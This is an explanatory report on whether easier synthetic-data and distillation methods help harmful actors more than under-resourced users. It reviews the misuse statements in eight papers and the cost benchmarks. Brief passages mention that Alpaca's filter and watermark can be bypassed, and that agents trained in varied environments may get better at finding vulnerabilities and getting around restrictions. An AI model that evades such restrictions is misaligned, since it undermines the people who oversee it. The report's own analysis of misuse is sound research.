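# Dual use of easier synthetic-data methods: the risk of helping harmful actors against the benefits of wider access

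## What is synthetic training data, and why could making it easier be a dual-use problem?

Synthetic training data are examples that one model writes or rewrites and developers use to train another. In language technology, an example might be a question with its answer, or a product review labeled positive or negative. People used to produce most training examples by hand. Large language models can now produce them in bulk at a small fraction of the price, and researchers keep publishing methods that make the work even simpler. This helps anyone who needs a model for a narrow task but lacks the money or expertise to build one. It may also help people who would use such a model to defraud, spy on or silence others. Researchers call this possibility "dual use".

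### How developers build a specialised model

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, most of them from the web. The model learns the patterns of language and a good deal of general knowledge. For a leading system, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost everyone who wants a specialised model instead starts from one that someone else has already pre-trained, often an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and run the model without the developer's involvement.

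The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on examples of one task. Suppose a company wants to sort incoming messages into complaints, questions and praise. Each training example pairs a message with its correct category, called the label. The model predicts a label for the message, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct label slightly more probable. Fine-tuning does not always take many examples. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which small models outperformed much larger general ones after training on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples per task.

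Labels were long the expensive part of training data because nobody could collect them for free. Developers scrape pre-training text from the public internet at almost no cost, according to *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025). The paper estimates, for 64 models, that paying people to write that text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. But no website holds several thousand messages to one company, sorted into that company's own categories. People have to read and sort them, for $1 to $50 an hour according to figures the paper cites. Annotators also disagree about what counts as a complaint, so a careful project pays several of them to read the same message.

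The company could instead instruct a large general model to sort each message. *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why many organisations would rather not. Large models cost more to run and respond more slowly, their results vary with the wording of the instruction, and for many applications in the United States it is illegal to share users' data with the model's provider. A small model on the owner's own machine avoids these problems. Someone with harmful purposes may also want one, because no provider can see or refuse what a model does on a private machine.

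### A harmless example: finding passengers in distress

In *Model in Distress* (2026), researchers from the AI company PleIAs, the Paris transport operator RATP and two universities built a model that flags passengers in distress from tweets about French public transport. They had about 30 million real tweets, but few usable labels, and privacy law made the tweets difficult to share, so they used models to generate the training data instead.

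The researchers first had a large commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, annotate 3,000 real tweets with whether the passenger was in distress, what had happened, where, and the tone of the tweet. They used these annotations to fine-tune several mid-sized open-weight models. One of these learned to do the reverse of annotation, writing a tweet to match a given event and mood. Starting from older tweets, this pipeline produced 1.7 million synthetic ones, whose labels were known because each tweet had been written to match its label. The researchers discarded about 14,000 that were too similar to real tweets and used the rest to train a model with 600 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

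The model that produces the training data is called the teacher, and the model trained on that data is called the student. Here, Gemini was the teacher for the mid-sized models, which were then the teachers for the small one.

To test the result, the researchers had people judge 2,000 real tweets. Each tweet went to 9 to 11 annotators, so labelling the test set alone for a single yes-or-no question took about 20,000 human judgements. Two versions of the student agreed with the majority verdict on 78 and 79.5 per cent of the tweets. Mistral 3 Large, a general model more than a thousand times the student's size, reached 78.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 72.2. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing French model of only 110 million parameters on the same synthetic tweets, and it scored 79.3. The better student beat the best general model by only one percentage point, but the students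 are far cheaper to run. The method needs some real text to start from, and *Model in Distress* says plainly that the method will not work where none exists.

A much smaller effort can be enough. Pecher and colleagues gave an open-weight teacher model ten human-labelled examples at a time and asked for more like them, until they had 200 for every label. They did this in 11 languages, from English to Welsh and Telugu, for tasks such as working out what the user of a virtual assistant wants. Averaged over tasks, student models outperformed their teacher after about 50 synthetic examples. The comparison somewhat favours the students, because the teacher had to classify without seeing any examples, while the data it wrote was based on real ones. On sentiment, a task that large models already handle well, ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic data did not beat the teacher. Synthetic and human-labelled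 data worked equally well for fine-tuning up to about 100 examples, but by 400, human-labelled data led by as much as 10 percentage points in the less widely used languages.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price gap for preference data, in which each example contains two replies to the same request and a mark for the better one. A human-labelled example costs about $1.30, an estimate based on the wage bill of one crowdwork project from 2022, and a synthetic one costs between one and two cents. For the cheaper of the paper's two tasks, $100 buys 76 human examples or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones. Here too, the synthetic data brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the gains levelled off.

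Passing some of a teacher model's abilities to a student in this way is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but that it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose parameters are secret. They write that distillation, together with methods that spread training over many separate machines, increasingly lets "less well-resourced actors" develop powerful systems. Such actors could include both rural clinics and small criminal groups.

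A company that offers a teacher model only through its own servers can refuse requests and set conditions. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited customers from using its models to build competing ones, as Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledged when they used an OpenAI model as a teacher. With an open-weight teacher, no company can refuse requests at the time of use. Banerjee and colleagues used open-weight models for every role, as writer, judge and student, so they did not need any company's continuing cooperation.

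### What "dual use" means

The term "dual use" is older than language models and has several senses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. The European definition is similar. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the 2021 EU regulation, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". This definition is used to determine who needs a licence to export what, and the controlled items range from nuclear materials to navigation equipment. The regulation also covers some non-military uses, such as surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for repression. But it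 was written for exporters, and its central distinction between civil and military use does not capture a civilian who fills a shopping site with fake reviews.

At the other extreme, some authors call a technology dual-use if people could use it for good or bad purposes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) object in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that this definition would include kitchen knives, and they suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, took a similar approach to large AI models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of dual use for AI and borrowed from the order, whose criteria include "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". This criterion is close to the concern about synthetic data, but the order applied it to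 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language technology, have mostly argued over two of their own definitions of dual use. *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) introduced dual use to the field as the problem that well-meant research can have "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers, drew up a checklist for them, and defined dual use as the "malicious reuse" of code, data, models and other research products whose makers meant no harm.

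Kaffee and colleagues seem too harsh when they criticise Hovy and Spruit's older definition for leaving out malicious reuse. "Unintended" in that definition describes the researcher's intentions, so it covers both malicious and accidental harm. Most of Hovy and Spruit's examples involve somebody else who means harm, such as a censor who uses text classification to find hidden messages, or an analyst of writing style who unmasks a political dissenter. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, also reads the definition this way and prefers it because it is broader. His survey of colleagues illustrates that breadth, since the dual-use issues they named include phishing and disinformation, but also the water consumption of data centres and the loss of variety in language.

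Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use excludes harm that nobody intends, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful from the outset, and their example is software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. If the passenger-distress model overlooked distress in tweets written in heavy slang, that would be a serious fault but not dual use. It would be dual use if a government used the published method to identify its critics. A project designed from the start to identify those critics would fall outside the definition, because it would have no innocent purpose to misuse.

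This report uses the narrower definition of "dual use" because it better suits the question of whether easier methods help harmful actors. Bias and malice call for different evidence and different remedies. Developers can correct a biased student model with better data, but better data only make a model built for malicious use more effective. However, Kaffee and colleagues distinguish "violence", which they count as harm, from "sanction", which they describe as violence that those in power regard as justified. Taken literally, this distinction could excuse a state that censors its opponents. This report therefore defines a harmful actor as any person, group or state that intends to use language technology to injure, deceive or oppress others, even if the actor believes this is justified.

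### The argument in five premises

A finished distress detector is of little use to a harmful actor, but the method used to build it may be more useful because it is not limited to public transport or French. *Model in Distress* recommends its pipeline for other subjects and languages, and Pecher and colleagues used a single method of their own for tasks ranging from news topics to sarcasm. Such methods are worth publishing largely because they are general, which is also why some authors discuss misuse in an ethics statement, the part of a paper that deals with possible harms. Viswanathan and colleagues concede in theirs that their tool might help malicious people who lack technical skill, but argue that wider access is worth the risk.

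Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Easier synthetic data lowers the cost of building a specialised language model, in skill and time as well as money.
2. That cost was holding some harmful actors back.
3. The new method gives those actors something they could not have got otherwise.
4. The method also helps legitimate users.
5. The help outweighs the harm.

The conclusion is that researchers should publish the method openly. The first three premises are separate claims that together make the case for concern. A method can make a model cheaper without changing what any criminal does, if cost was never the obstacle. Cheaper data would help a fraud ring that lacked training data, but not one whose difficulty is moving stolen money past the banks.

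Premise 3 concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it. A new method might help someone a lot if they would otherwise have to hire annotators, but very little if they could get the same text from a public chatbot or build the same classifier with existing software.

An author who rejects any of these three claims can defend publication without weighing harms against benefits, because publication would add no harm. Only someone who accepts all three needs the last two.

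The legitimate users in premise 4 are mainly under-resourced practitioners, who have a good use for a specialised model but lack the money, labelled data, computing power or expertise to build or run one. The new method's benefit to them, like its risk, depends on what existing tools already offer. If those tools already gave harmful actors most of what they wanted, they may have done as much for a charity or a small hospital, and the new method would then add less benefit as well as less risk.

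Premise 5 differs from the others because it compares gains and losses that fall on different people. A transport company may benefit from answering its passengers faster, while other people suffer if someone uses the same method for fraud. The harms may also be rare but severe and the benefits common but modest, so counting the users on each side would not show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, even if such a count were possible.

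## What do authors of synthetic-data papers say about misuse?

Authors seldom set out all five premises. Most of the eight statements below are a paragraph or two long, and several include only one sentence weighing risks against benefits. The statements date from 2023, 2024 and 2026. They came from a search, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of reply is. A search for statements about misuse also tends to miss papers that never mention it.

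### Stanford's release of Alpaca

The earliest and fullest statement is in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which announced a Stanford University model that answers requests like a chatbot. The group used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of requests and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on them for less than another $100. It published the recipe, data and code, put a demonstration of the model online, and explained in the same post why it thought the release was justified.

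Publishing the recipe, the group wrote, "reveals the feasibility of certain capabilities" and so helps more people, "including bad actors", to build models that could do harm. The danger lies partly in people learning that such a model is possible at that price, and that knowledge cannot be withdrawn. But the group argued that awareness of the danger might prompt "swift defensive action", especially from academics, who would now have a model for safety research, and that the benefits for the research community outweighed the risks "of this particular release". Academics had until then lacked an easily accessible model close in ability to the commercial ones, which made it hard for them to study why such models state falsehoods or repeat stereotypes. The post therefore presents fellow researchers as the beneficiaries and does not mention charities or small hospitals.

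The group argued instead that also releasing the data, the code and the model's parameters would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was simple enough for others to repeat. This argument about marginal risk takes for granted the risk the group had just created by releasing the recipe, so it can justify releasing everything else but not the recipe itself. The group did not publish the parameters straight away. It said this was because it had asked Meta for guidance, since Alpaca was a modified version of Meta's model, and did not cite misuse as a reason.

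The group named spam, fraud and disinformation as possible harms of the online demonstration. It had some grounds for this, since its post included an example of Alpaca writing fluent misinformation. The group ran a filter to catch harmful content and watermarked every output with a hidden statistical pattern that sometimes let others recognise Alpaca's text. It admitted that people could get round both measures once they had the parameters, or by training a similar model themselves, which the published recipe allowed. The group meant the measures more to encourage good habits among developers than to stop a determined person.

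The group later added a note to the post saying it had taken the demonstration down. It cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. Of the eight works, only this post reports how well its own safeguard worked.

### Three statements from one group at Carnegie Mellon

Later in 2023, Viswanathan and colleagues published Prompt2Model, which turns a written description of a task into a small trained model. *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets* (Gandhi, Gala et al., 2024) introduced DataTune, and *Training Task Experts through Retrieval Based Distillation* (Ge, Jia et al., 2024) introduced ReBase. Both systems find existing public datasets and have a large model rewrite them to suit a new task. Vijay Viswanathan and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote all three papers,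 so the three ethics statements are not independent opinions, although they make different claims.

Viswanathan and colleagues took their worry about unskilled malicious users from a 2022 study of open-source deepfake software. They gave two reasons for publishing despite this risk. They believed the benefits of wider access outweigh it, and they wrote that "a low barrier to entry for generating harmful data already exists", because anyone can type a request into a web chatbot.

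That second reason concerns harmful text, whereas Prompt2Model produces a model that its owner can run privately. Elsewhere, the paper treats this difference as the reason for the work. The introduction presents Prompt2Model as a way to get from trying out an idea on a large model to having something fit for practical use, and the main result is that its small models beat the OpenAI model used to train them on two of three tasks. The ethics statement, however, treats the chatbot as a good enough substitute for such a model. Both could be true if harmful actors need only text and legitimate users need a model, but the paper does not argue this.

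They also considered whether the tool would produce toxic or inaccurate training data, and judged this "no more of a risk" than with the model that writes the data. They thought drawing on existing datasets might even reduce the risk, but said this needed more investigation. This part of the statement covers accidental harm and does not address deliberate misuse.

Gandhi and colleagues cited the same deepfake study but made a weaker claim about benefits and a broader one about risk. They wrote only that they "hope that these risks are balanced by the benefits". They wrote that the potential for misuse was "likely no greater" than the potential harms of "the underlying open-source large language models". The comparison is now with open-weight models instead of chatbots, and it fits only part of their system. The student in their experiments was an open-weight model, Mistral-7B, but the models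 that planned and carried out the rewriting were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are available only through OpenAI.

The phrase "no greater" is also ambiguous. Gandhi and colleagues may have meant that DataTune adds nothing to what people can already do with an open-weight model. Literally, the phrase means that DataTune causes no more harm than the underlying models, which could be true even if DataTune added a lot of harm.

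Ge and colleagues dropped the claim that the risk already exists. They wrote that making it easier to generate training data for many tasks could make language technology more accessible to people "with the intention to do harm". "We argue that this harm is outweighed", they continued, by the possible benefits for practitioners who cannot deploy very large models themselves. They gave no argument for this. Instead, they expressed the hope that users will write and check their instructions to the teacher model carefully, which does not address deliberate misuse. Still, this is the clearest of the three statements, because it names a harmful actor and a beneficiary and does not suggest that the method makes no difference. It also raises two concerns that the other two omit: that developers will train models on data no person has checked, and that crowdworkers may lose their place in the AI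 economy.

All three papers contain admissions elsewhere that bear on who benefits:

- Viswanathan and colleagues warned that their teacher model, which had probably learned mostly from English, might widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.
- Gandhi and colleagues noted that DataTune must query a large model for every row of data, which could exclude researchers without steady access to one.
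- Ge and colleagues said that they could make no claims about settings where models like Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4 are too expensive or demanding to use.

The last of these limits only comes close to undercutting the benefit that Ge and colleagues claimed, because someone who cannot run a very large model may still be able to pay a company for brief use of one. In one of their experiments, the teacher's work cost 11 cents. None of the three ethics statements discusses how these limits might also reduce the benefits.

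### Statements from 2026

The four statements from 2026 acknowledge, in varying detail, that misuse is possible, but none claims that the benefits outweigh it. This may not be a trend, because there are few statements and three of the four earlier ones share authors.

Researchers at Google and the Swiss university EPFL built Simula, which generates a dataset from a description without needing any examples. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) write that the system has "a dual-use potential" because it gives its user such fine control over what the data contain. Malicious actors could use that control to produce datasets that spread stereotypes or misinformation. This concern is unusual because it has little to do with cost. Simula needs up to five times as many model calls per example as the simple method the researchers compared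 it with. It would help a harmful actor mainly by giving them better data, so the concern bears more on premise 3 (that the method offers something new) than on premise 1 (that it lowers the cost).

Davidson and colleagues name malicious actors, but the protections they describe are against accidental harm. They write that Simula's features reduce the risk of such harms "happening inadvertently". A developer can trace how each example was generated, measure which parts of a subject the dataset covers, and score the examples for qualities such as prejudice. These checks would help someone who had produced a biased dataset by mistake, but they would not hinder someone who wanted one, and might help that person confirm that the dataset had turned out as intended.

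*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a general tool for producing synthetic data. It is more specific than the other papers about both benefits and misuses. It lists researchers, startups and organisations "with constrained annotation budgets" as beneficiaries, but cautions that the savings depend on what the user spends on models and human review. It also says that people could use such tools to generate persuasive text, phishing-like messages, biased personas and "task-specific datasets for harmful automation". The last item is the concern in premise 1, that someone builds a dataset to train a model for a harmful job.

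Greco and colleagues do not say whether the risk or the benefit is larger. They list what "responsible use requires", including records of where data came from, checks for bias and privacy, and limits on who can use sensitive pipelines. The user is responsible for all of this. The company could hardly enforce it, since anyone may download the software under an open licence and connect it to a model of their choice, including one on a private server.

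Their evidence of benefit is stronger than that in any of the earlier papers, because people had already used the tool at scale. By their count, it had helped produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of synthetic data. But their named examples do not match the beneficiaries in their statement very well, because they are large companies rather than organisations struggling to pay for a few hundred labels. The security company CrowdStrike used the tool to build a model that writes database queries, and the Japanese technology company NTT DATA used personas made with it to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000.

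The other two papers from 2026 include the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete. One of them, *It's All Training*, comes from several European universities and the company PleIAs, which also worked on the passenger-distress model. It describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and a family of small models trained only on that corpus. On the checklist, the researchers answered "Yes" when asked whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society, but explained that they do not discuss the negative ones in detail because the models are small and much less capable than the leading systems, and the data come from openly licensed encyclopedic sources. Asked about safeguards against misuse, they answered "N/A" and wrote that what they released poses "limited dual-use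 risk".

The SYNTH researchers offer one piece of evidence for this: an outside model that rates documents scored SYNTH level with Wikipedia text on integrity and safety. This suggests that the released text is clean, but it has no bearing on what people might do with the method. The researchers recommend the method for building specialised models and adapted it to telecommunications themselves. A model's small size is also little reassurance when it has only one job, as the passenger-distress detector showed. The researchers list a lower barrier to training small models as one of the positive effects of their work, but do not mention that the barrier is also lower for people who want to cause harm.

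They also withheld the code that generates the data and trains the models. They do not give misuse as the reason, and they say the paper documents the method well enough for others to rebuild it.

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) studied how best to spend a synthetic-data budget when training agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. They write that training an agent in many different environments may make it more useful but also better at finding vulnerabilities and getting around restrictions. They recommend isolating such agents, giving them as few permissions as possible, and testing them for misuse. Yet they answer the checklist question about safeguards with "N/A" and the explanation "This paper poses no such risks."

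The two passages conflict less than they appear to. The checklist question is about releases with a high risk of misuse, and He and colleagues describe their contribution as a framework for measuring and allocating data. They may have judged that the risk from their release was not high. But someone who read only the checklist would not learn that they had considered any risk.

### Five kinds of reply

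The replies fall into five kinds, and several authors give more than one.

| Reply | Premise it turns on | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh the harm | 4 and 5 | Taori and colleagues; Viswanathan and colleagues; Ge and colleagues; Gandhi and colleagues, as a hope |
| The release adds little or no risk | Denies 3 | Taori and colleagues, for everything except the recipe and the demonstration; Viswanathan and colleagues; Gandhi and colleagues; *It's All Training* |
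| Openness helps defenders | 5 | Taori and colleagues |
| Safeguards reduce the harm | 5 | Taori and colleagues; Ge and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues; Greco and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| The question does not apply | Denies 1, 2 or 3 without saying which | *It's All Training*; He and colleagues |

The authors who say that benefits outweigh harm have some evidence for premise 4, that the method helps legitimate users. Their experiments show that it produces working models at low cost. None of the four papers shows that under-resourced practitioners adopted the method, though they could hardly have shown this on the day of release. The authors only assert premise 5, using the verbs "believe", "hope" and "argue", and nobody estimates how much harm might follow or how likely it is. An ethics statement leaves little room for such an estimate, and perhaps nobody could have made a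 good one. The authors also disagree about whose benefit they are weighing. Taori and colleagues meant academic researchers, Viswanathan and colleagues people without the expertise to design a model, and Ge and colleagues people without the means to run a large one.

Claims that a method adds little or no risk depend on what the researchers assume is already available. Taori and colleagues pointed to their own recipe, Viswanathan and colleagues to chatbots, and Gandhi and colleagues to open-weight models. The SYNTH researchers compared their models with the leading systems, which addresses the models' capability more than what else a harmful actor could use. These alternatives exist, so the claims have some basis, but none of the researchers compared what a harmful actor could do using the alternative with what they could do using the new method.

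Only Taori and colleagues argue that publication helps defenders, and they say just that it "might". Greco and colleagues provide better evidence, though they don't use it to make this argument. They report that APTO, one of the users they list, drew on synthetic profiles of Japanese people to test how a model handled attacks involving elderly users. After safety fine-tuning, the success rate of the attacks fell from 6 per cent to zero across 100 attempts. This small test of one model shows that synthetic data can be used for defence, but not that defenders gain more than attackers do from the same tools.

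The safeguards differ most in whom they bind. Alpaca's filter and watermark applied to every user of the demonstration, but not to anyone who followed the recipe themselves. The measures in the other four papers, which are checking data, keeping records and isolating agents, all need the user's cooperation. Careful users who follow this advice will cause fewer accidents, but someone who intends harm will ignore it, so it does little for premise 5 as a reply to dual use in the narrower sense. None of the eight groups says that it withheld a method, dataset or model because someone might misuse it. The closest case is the Alpaca demonstration, which was closed after the recipe was already public.

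An answer of "N/A" is the hardest to assess because readers cannot tell which premise the author rejects. The SYNTH researchers at least gave reasons that others can dispute. He et al. gave none on the checklist, and their discussion of security suggests that they would not deny premise 1.

No group offers evidence on premise 2, that the cost of building a model was holding some harmful actors back. Taori et al. and Ge et al. wrote as if it might be true, since they worried that easier methods would bring in more such people. Viswanathan et al. and Gandhi et al. did cite research, but it concerned deepfake software, whose users want fake images and video. Benchmark experiments cannot show whether a fraudster or a censor has ever gone without a language model for lack of training data, because answering that requires evidence about those people.

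## How far do these methods lower the cost and skill of building a language model?

Benchmark experiments can test premise 1, that easier synthetic data reduce the money, time and skill needed to build a specialised model, though they cannot show what limits fraudsters. Prompt2Model, DataTune and ReBase are a good place to start because they measure what the main steps contributed. Their scores are out of date, since the models involved date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's, but later systems follow much the same plan and automate more of it.

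### How Prompt2Model works

The user writes the kind of instruction one might give a chatbot, such as a request to answer questions about a passage of text, and can add a few worked examples. Viswanathan and colleagues built software that does most of the rest in six steps:

1. **Reading the prompt.** A language model separates the instruction from the examples. If the instruction is not in English, a translation service translates it.
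2. **Finding existing data.** The software searches the descriptions of datasets on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, and shows the user the 25 closest matches. The user picks one, or none, and points out which columns hold the input and the desired output.
3. **Generating examples.** The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, writes new examples. Each request includes a random handful of those it has already written, which discourages repetition. Without this measure, 120 of 200 generated questions were duplicates; with it, 25 were. Where the teacher has given different answers to the same question, the software keeps the most common one.
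4. **Choosing a student.** The software searches descriptions of pre-trained models, favours popular ones, and ignores any above a size limit (3 gigabytes unless the user changes it).
5. **Training.** The software fine-tunes the student on the found and generated examples together, with the same settings for every task. This takes about an hour.
6. **Testing.** The software scores the student on examples it has held back. It can also put up a simple web page where people can try the model.

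The user never has to label an example, design a model or choose training settings, and has a working model within a few hours.

Viswanathan and colleagues tried the system on three tasks. When answering questions about a passage of text, the student gave exactly the right answer 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for its teacher. When converting expressions of time into a standard form, the student scored 55.2 and the teacher 30.7 on a measure of how much the output overlaps with the correct text. The student had only 250 million parameters in both cases.

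The third task was to turn a request in Japanese into a line of Python code. The student scored 13.1 and the teacher 37.3. The generated data were repetitive, with 45 of the 5,000 examples asking, in different words, for the largest number in a list. The search for a student also went wrong, finding models that had learned several languages or code but none that had learned both. The student did better with parts of the system switched off, scoring 15.8 without the model search and 16.6 without the existing dataset. A user with no background in machine learning would have had little chance of discovering this.

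### What $5 of generated data bought

Viswanathan and colleagues also compared the price of different training data for the question-answering task. They used SQuAD, a test in which the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages, and excluded SQuAD's own training examples from the search.

| Training data | Examples | Cost of the data | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the teacher | 3,000 | about $5 | 44.20% |
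| An existing dataset | 3,000 | nothing | 56.79% |
| Both together | 6,000 | about $5 | 61.46% |
| Written by people for this task | 3,000 | about $540 | 61.64% |

The $540 is an estimate for 60 hours of work at $9 an hour, the rate paid to SQuAD's annotators. Prompt2Model's mixture performed almost as well for less than one per cent of that cost.

However, the student scored 17 points lower when trained only on generated data than when trained on human data, and more than 12 points lower than when trained on a free dataset of questions about children's books. Adding the generated examples to the free ones raised the score by less than five points, and some of that gain may have come from having twice as many examples. Most of the saving in this test therefore came from work that other people had already published.

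Generated data are not always the weaker part. For the time expressions, no relevant dataset existed, and the student beat its teacher with generated examples alone. The table compares equal numbers of examples, which favours human data because $5 would have bought only about 30 hand-written examples, not 3,000. Neither price includes the computing for training or the user's own time.

### Rewriting existing datasets

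The next two systems were designed to get more out of existing data. A public dataset seldom has quite the right form for a new task. For example, a user who wants a model that describes Python code in plain English may find a dataset of programming exercises with solutions but no descriptions. Gandhi and colleagues built DataTune, which uses GPT-4-Turbo to pick out the useful columns and write a plan for converting them. The cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo then applies the plan to each row, in this case by keeping the code and writing a description of it.

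The main advantage of rewriting existing examples is variety. When Gandhi and colleagues had a model write examples from scratch, more than half were near-duplicates on three of the five tasks they checked. Rewriting almost eliminated near-duplicates on those three tasks.

DataTune was tested on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests meant to be hard for language models. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 100 means as good as a human expert. Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on unmodified existing datasets lowered the average to 25.2. The average rose to 33.3 with generated data, 36.2 with DataTune's rewritten data, and 40.0 with Prompt2Model's mixture of existing and generated data. Mistral-7B did best, at 44.5, with DataTune's data and generated data combined. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 68.0 without fine-tuning.

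Scores varied widely between tasks around these averages. The best mixture scored 84.5 on describing code, ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 75.6, but only 8.1 on elementary mathematics, which is barely better than guessing. For medical questions in Russian, the conversion plan left out translating the finished examples back into Russian. DataTune scored 48.0 on that task, while Prompt2Model, with its simpler mixture, scored 86.0.

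ReBase, a method by Ge and colleagues, searches across datasets for individual rows that resemble the user's examples, rather than choosing whole datasets, and has Claude 3 Haiku rewrite them. For SQuAD, the rows came from 55 datasets. The share of examples with no near-duplicate was 97 per cent with ReBase, compared with 38 per cent with plain generation, and the student model, Llama 3 8B, gave exact answers 58.1 per cent of the time instead of 50.3. On the other three tests, ReBase beat plain generation by only one to two points. The fine-tuning needed a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a workstation.

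Ge and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on the Japanese-to-code task on which Prompt2Model had scored 13.1. It scored 28.4 before any fine-tuning, 37.0 after training on plainly generated data, and 38.2 with ReBase. More than half of the improvement over Prompt2Model came from using a better open-weight model, and very little came from ReBase's newer method of preparing data. Readers can easily miss the base model's contribution when a paper compares only methods.

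A student model's lead over its teacher also needs careful interpretation. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.8 per cent when Ge and colleagues questioned it directly, while a student trained on examples Haiku had rewritten scored 58.1 per cent. The 4.8 per cent almost certainly understates Haiku's reading ability, because an exact-match test gives no credit for a correct answer inside a full sentence. The student had probably learned, among other things, to answer in the form the test expects.

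### Costs and quality in 2025 and 2026

Generating data now costs even less. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 17,880 question-answer pairs for $14.34, less than a tenth of a cent per pair. The paper estimates that paying people to do this would have cost about $6,000, assuming a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day. At the $9 an hour in the Prompt2Model example, the same work would cost more than $14,000.

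The saving depends on which model is used as the teacher. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labelling the opinions in reviews. Having three crowdworkers label a review cost £0.41 in total. Labelling it with a model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent, but using GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the most expensive commercial models, would cost about 36 cents, not much less than the crowdworkers.

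Whether cheap synthetic data are good enough depends on how much the user could spend on human data instead. Banerjee and colleagues gave human and synthetic preference data the same budget, and synthetic data produced equal or better results at every level up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data produced better results on helpfulness for two of the three models, but still produced worse results on summarising text. Small amounts of human data could do harm. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41 per cent of the time before training, but only 20 per cent after training on $300 worth of human examples. It took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover its original score. Another model judged all these comparisons, though it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

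Unlike Viswanathan and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit in mixing the two kinds of data. The results are compatible because Prompt2Model took its existing data from the internet for free, so adding them did not reduce the budget for generated data. When the user has to pay for human examples, each one uses money that could have bought about 130 synthetic ones on the helpfulness task.

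NeMo Data Designer, the NVIDIA toolkit, is an example of current software. The user describes each column of the dataset. The toolkit fills some columns at random from a list, such as topics or levels of difficulty, has a model write others, and uses further columns to check the result. The user looks at a small sample, adjusts the description and then runs the whole job. In one case that Greco and colleagues report, the toolkit produced 300,000 candidate examples for training a model to turn plain-English requests into database queries, and automatic checks rejected about two-thirds of them. Training on the remaining 96,500 raised the model's score on a standard test from 26.8 to 41.8 per cent, compared with 38.3 per cent for a general model with 120 billion parameters. NTT DATA's expanded set of Japanese legal examples raised the share of questions answered correctly from 15.3 to 79.3 per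 cent.

Some developers, such as the SYNTH researchers, now train models without ordinary web text. According to *It's All Training*, their 600-million-parameter model came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on less than a hundredth as much text. The researchers then adapted it to telecommunications with synthetic text based on technical standards and Wikipedia, which raised its score on a test of the subject from 41.6 to 56.7 per cent.

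Most people still could not do this at home. The researchers used 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips and time on publicly funded supercomputers. Their models also contain little knowledge beyond the articles behind the data. The largest declined to answer questions on about 20 per cent of the subjects in its source articles and about 67 per cent of those outside them. For a single narrow task, fine-tuning an existing model remains much cheaper.

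### Barriers that have fallen

This evidence supports Premise 1 well, especially on cost. Labeling costs have fallen the most, by a factor of at least 100 in most of these comparisons. Several of the human prices are estimates, but no plausible correction to wages would eliminate a difference that large. The saving is smaller for users who need only a few hundred examples, because people could label those for a few hundred dollars.

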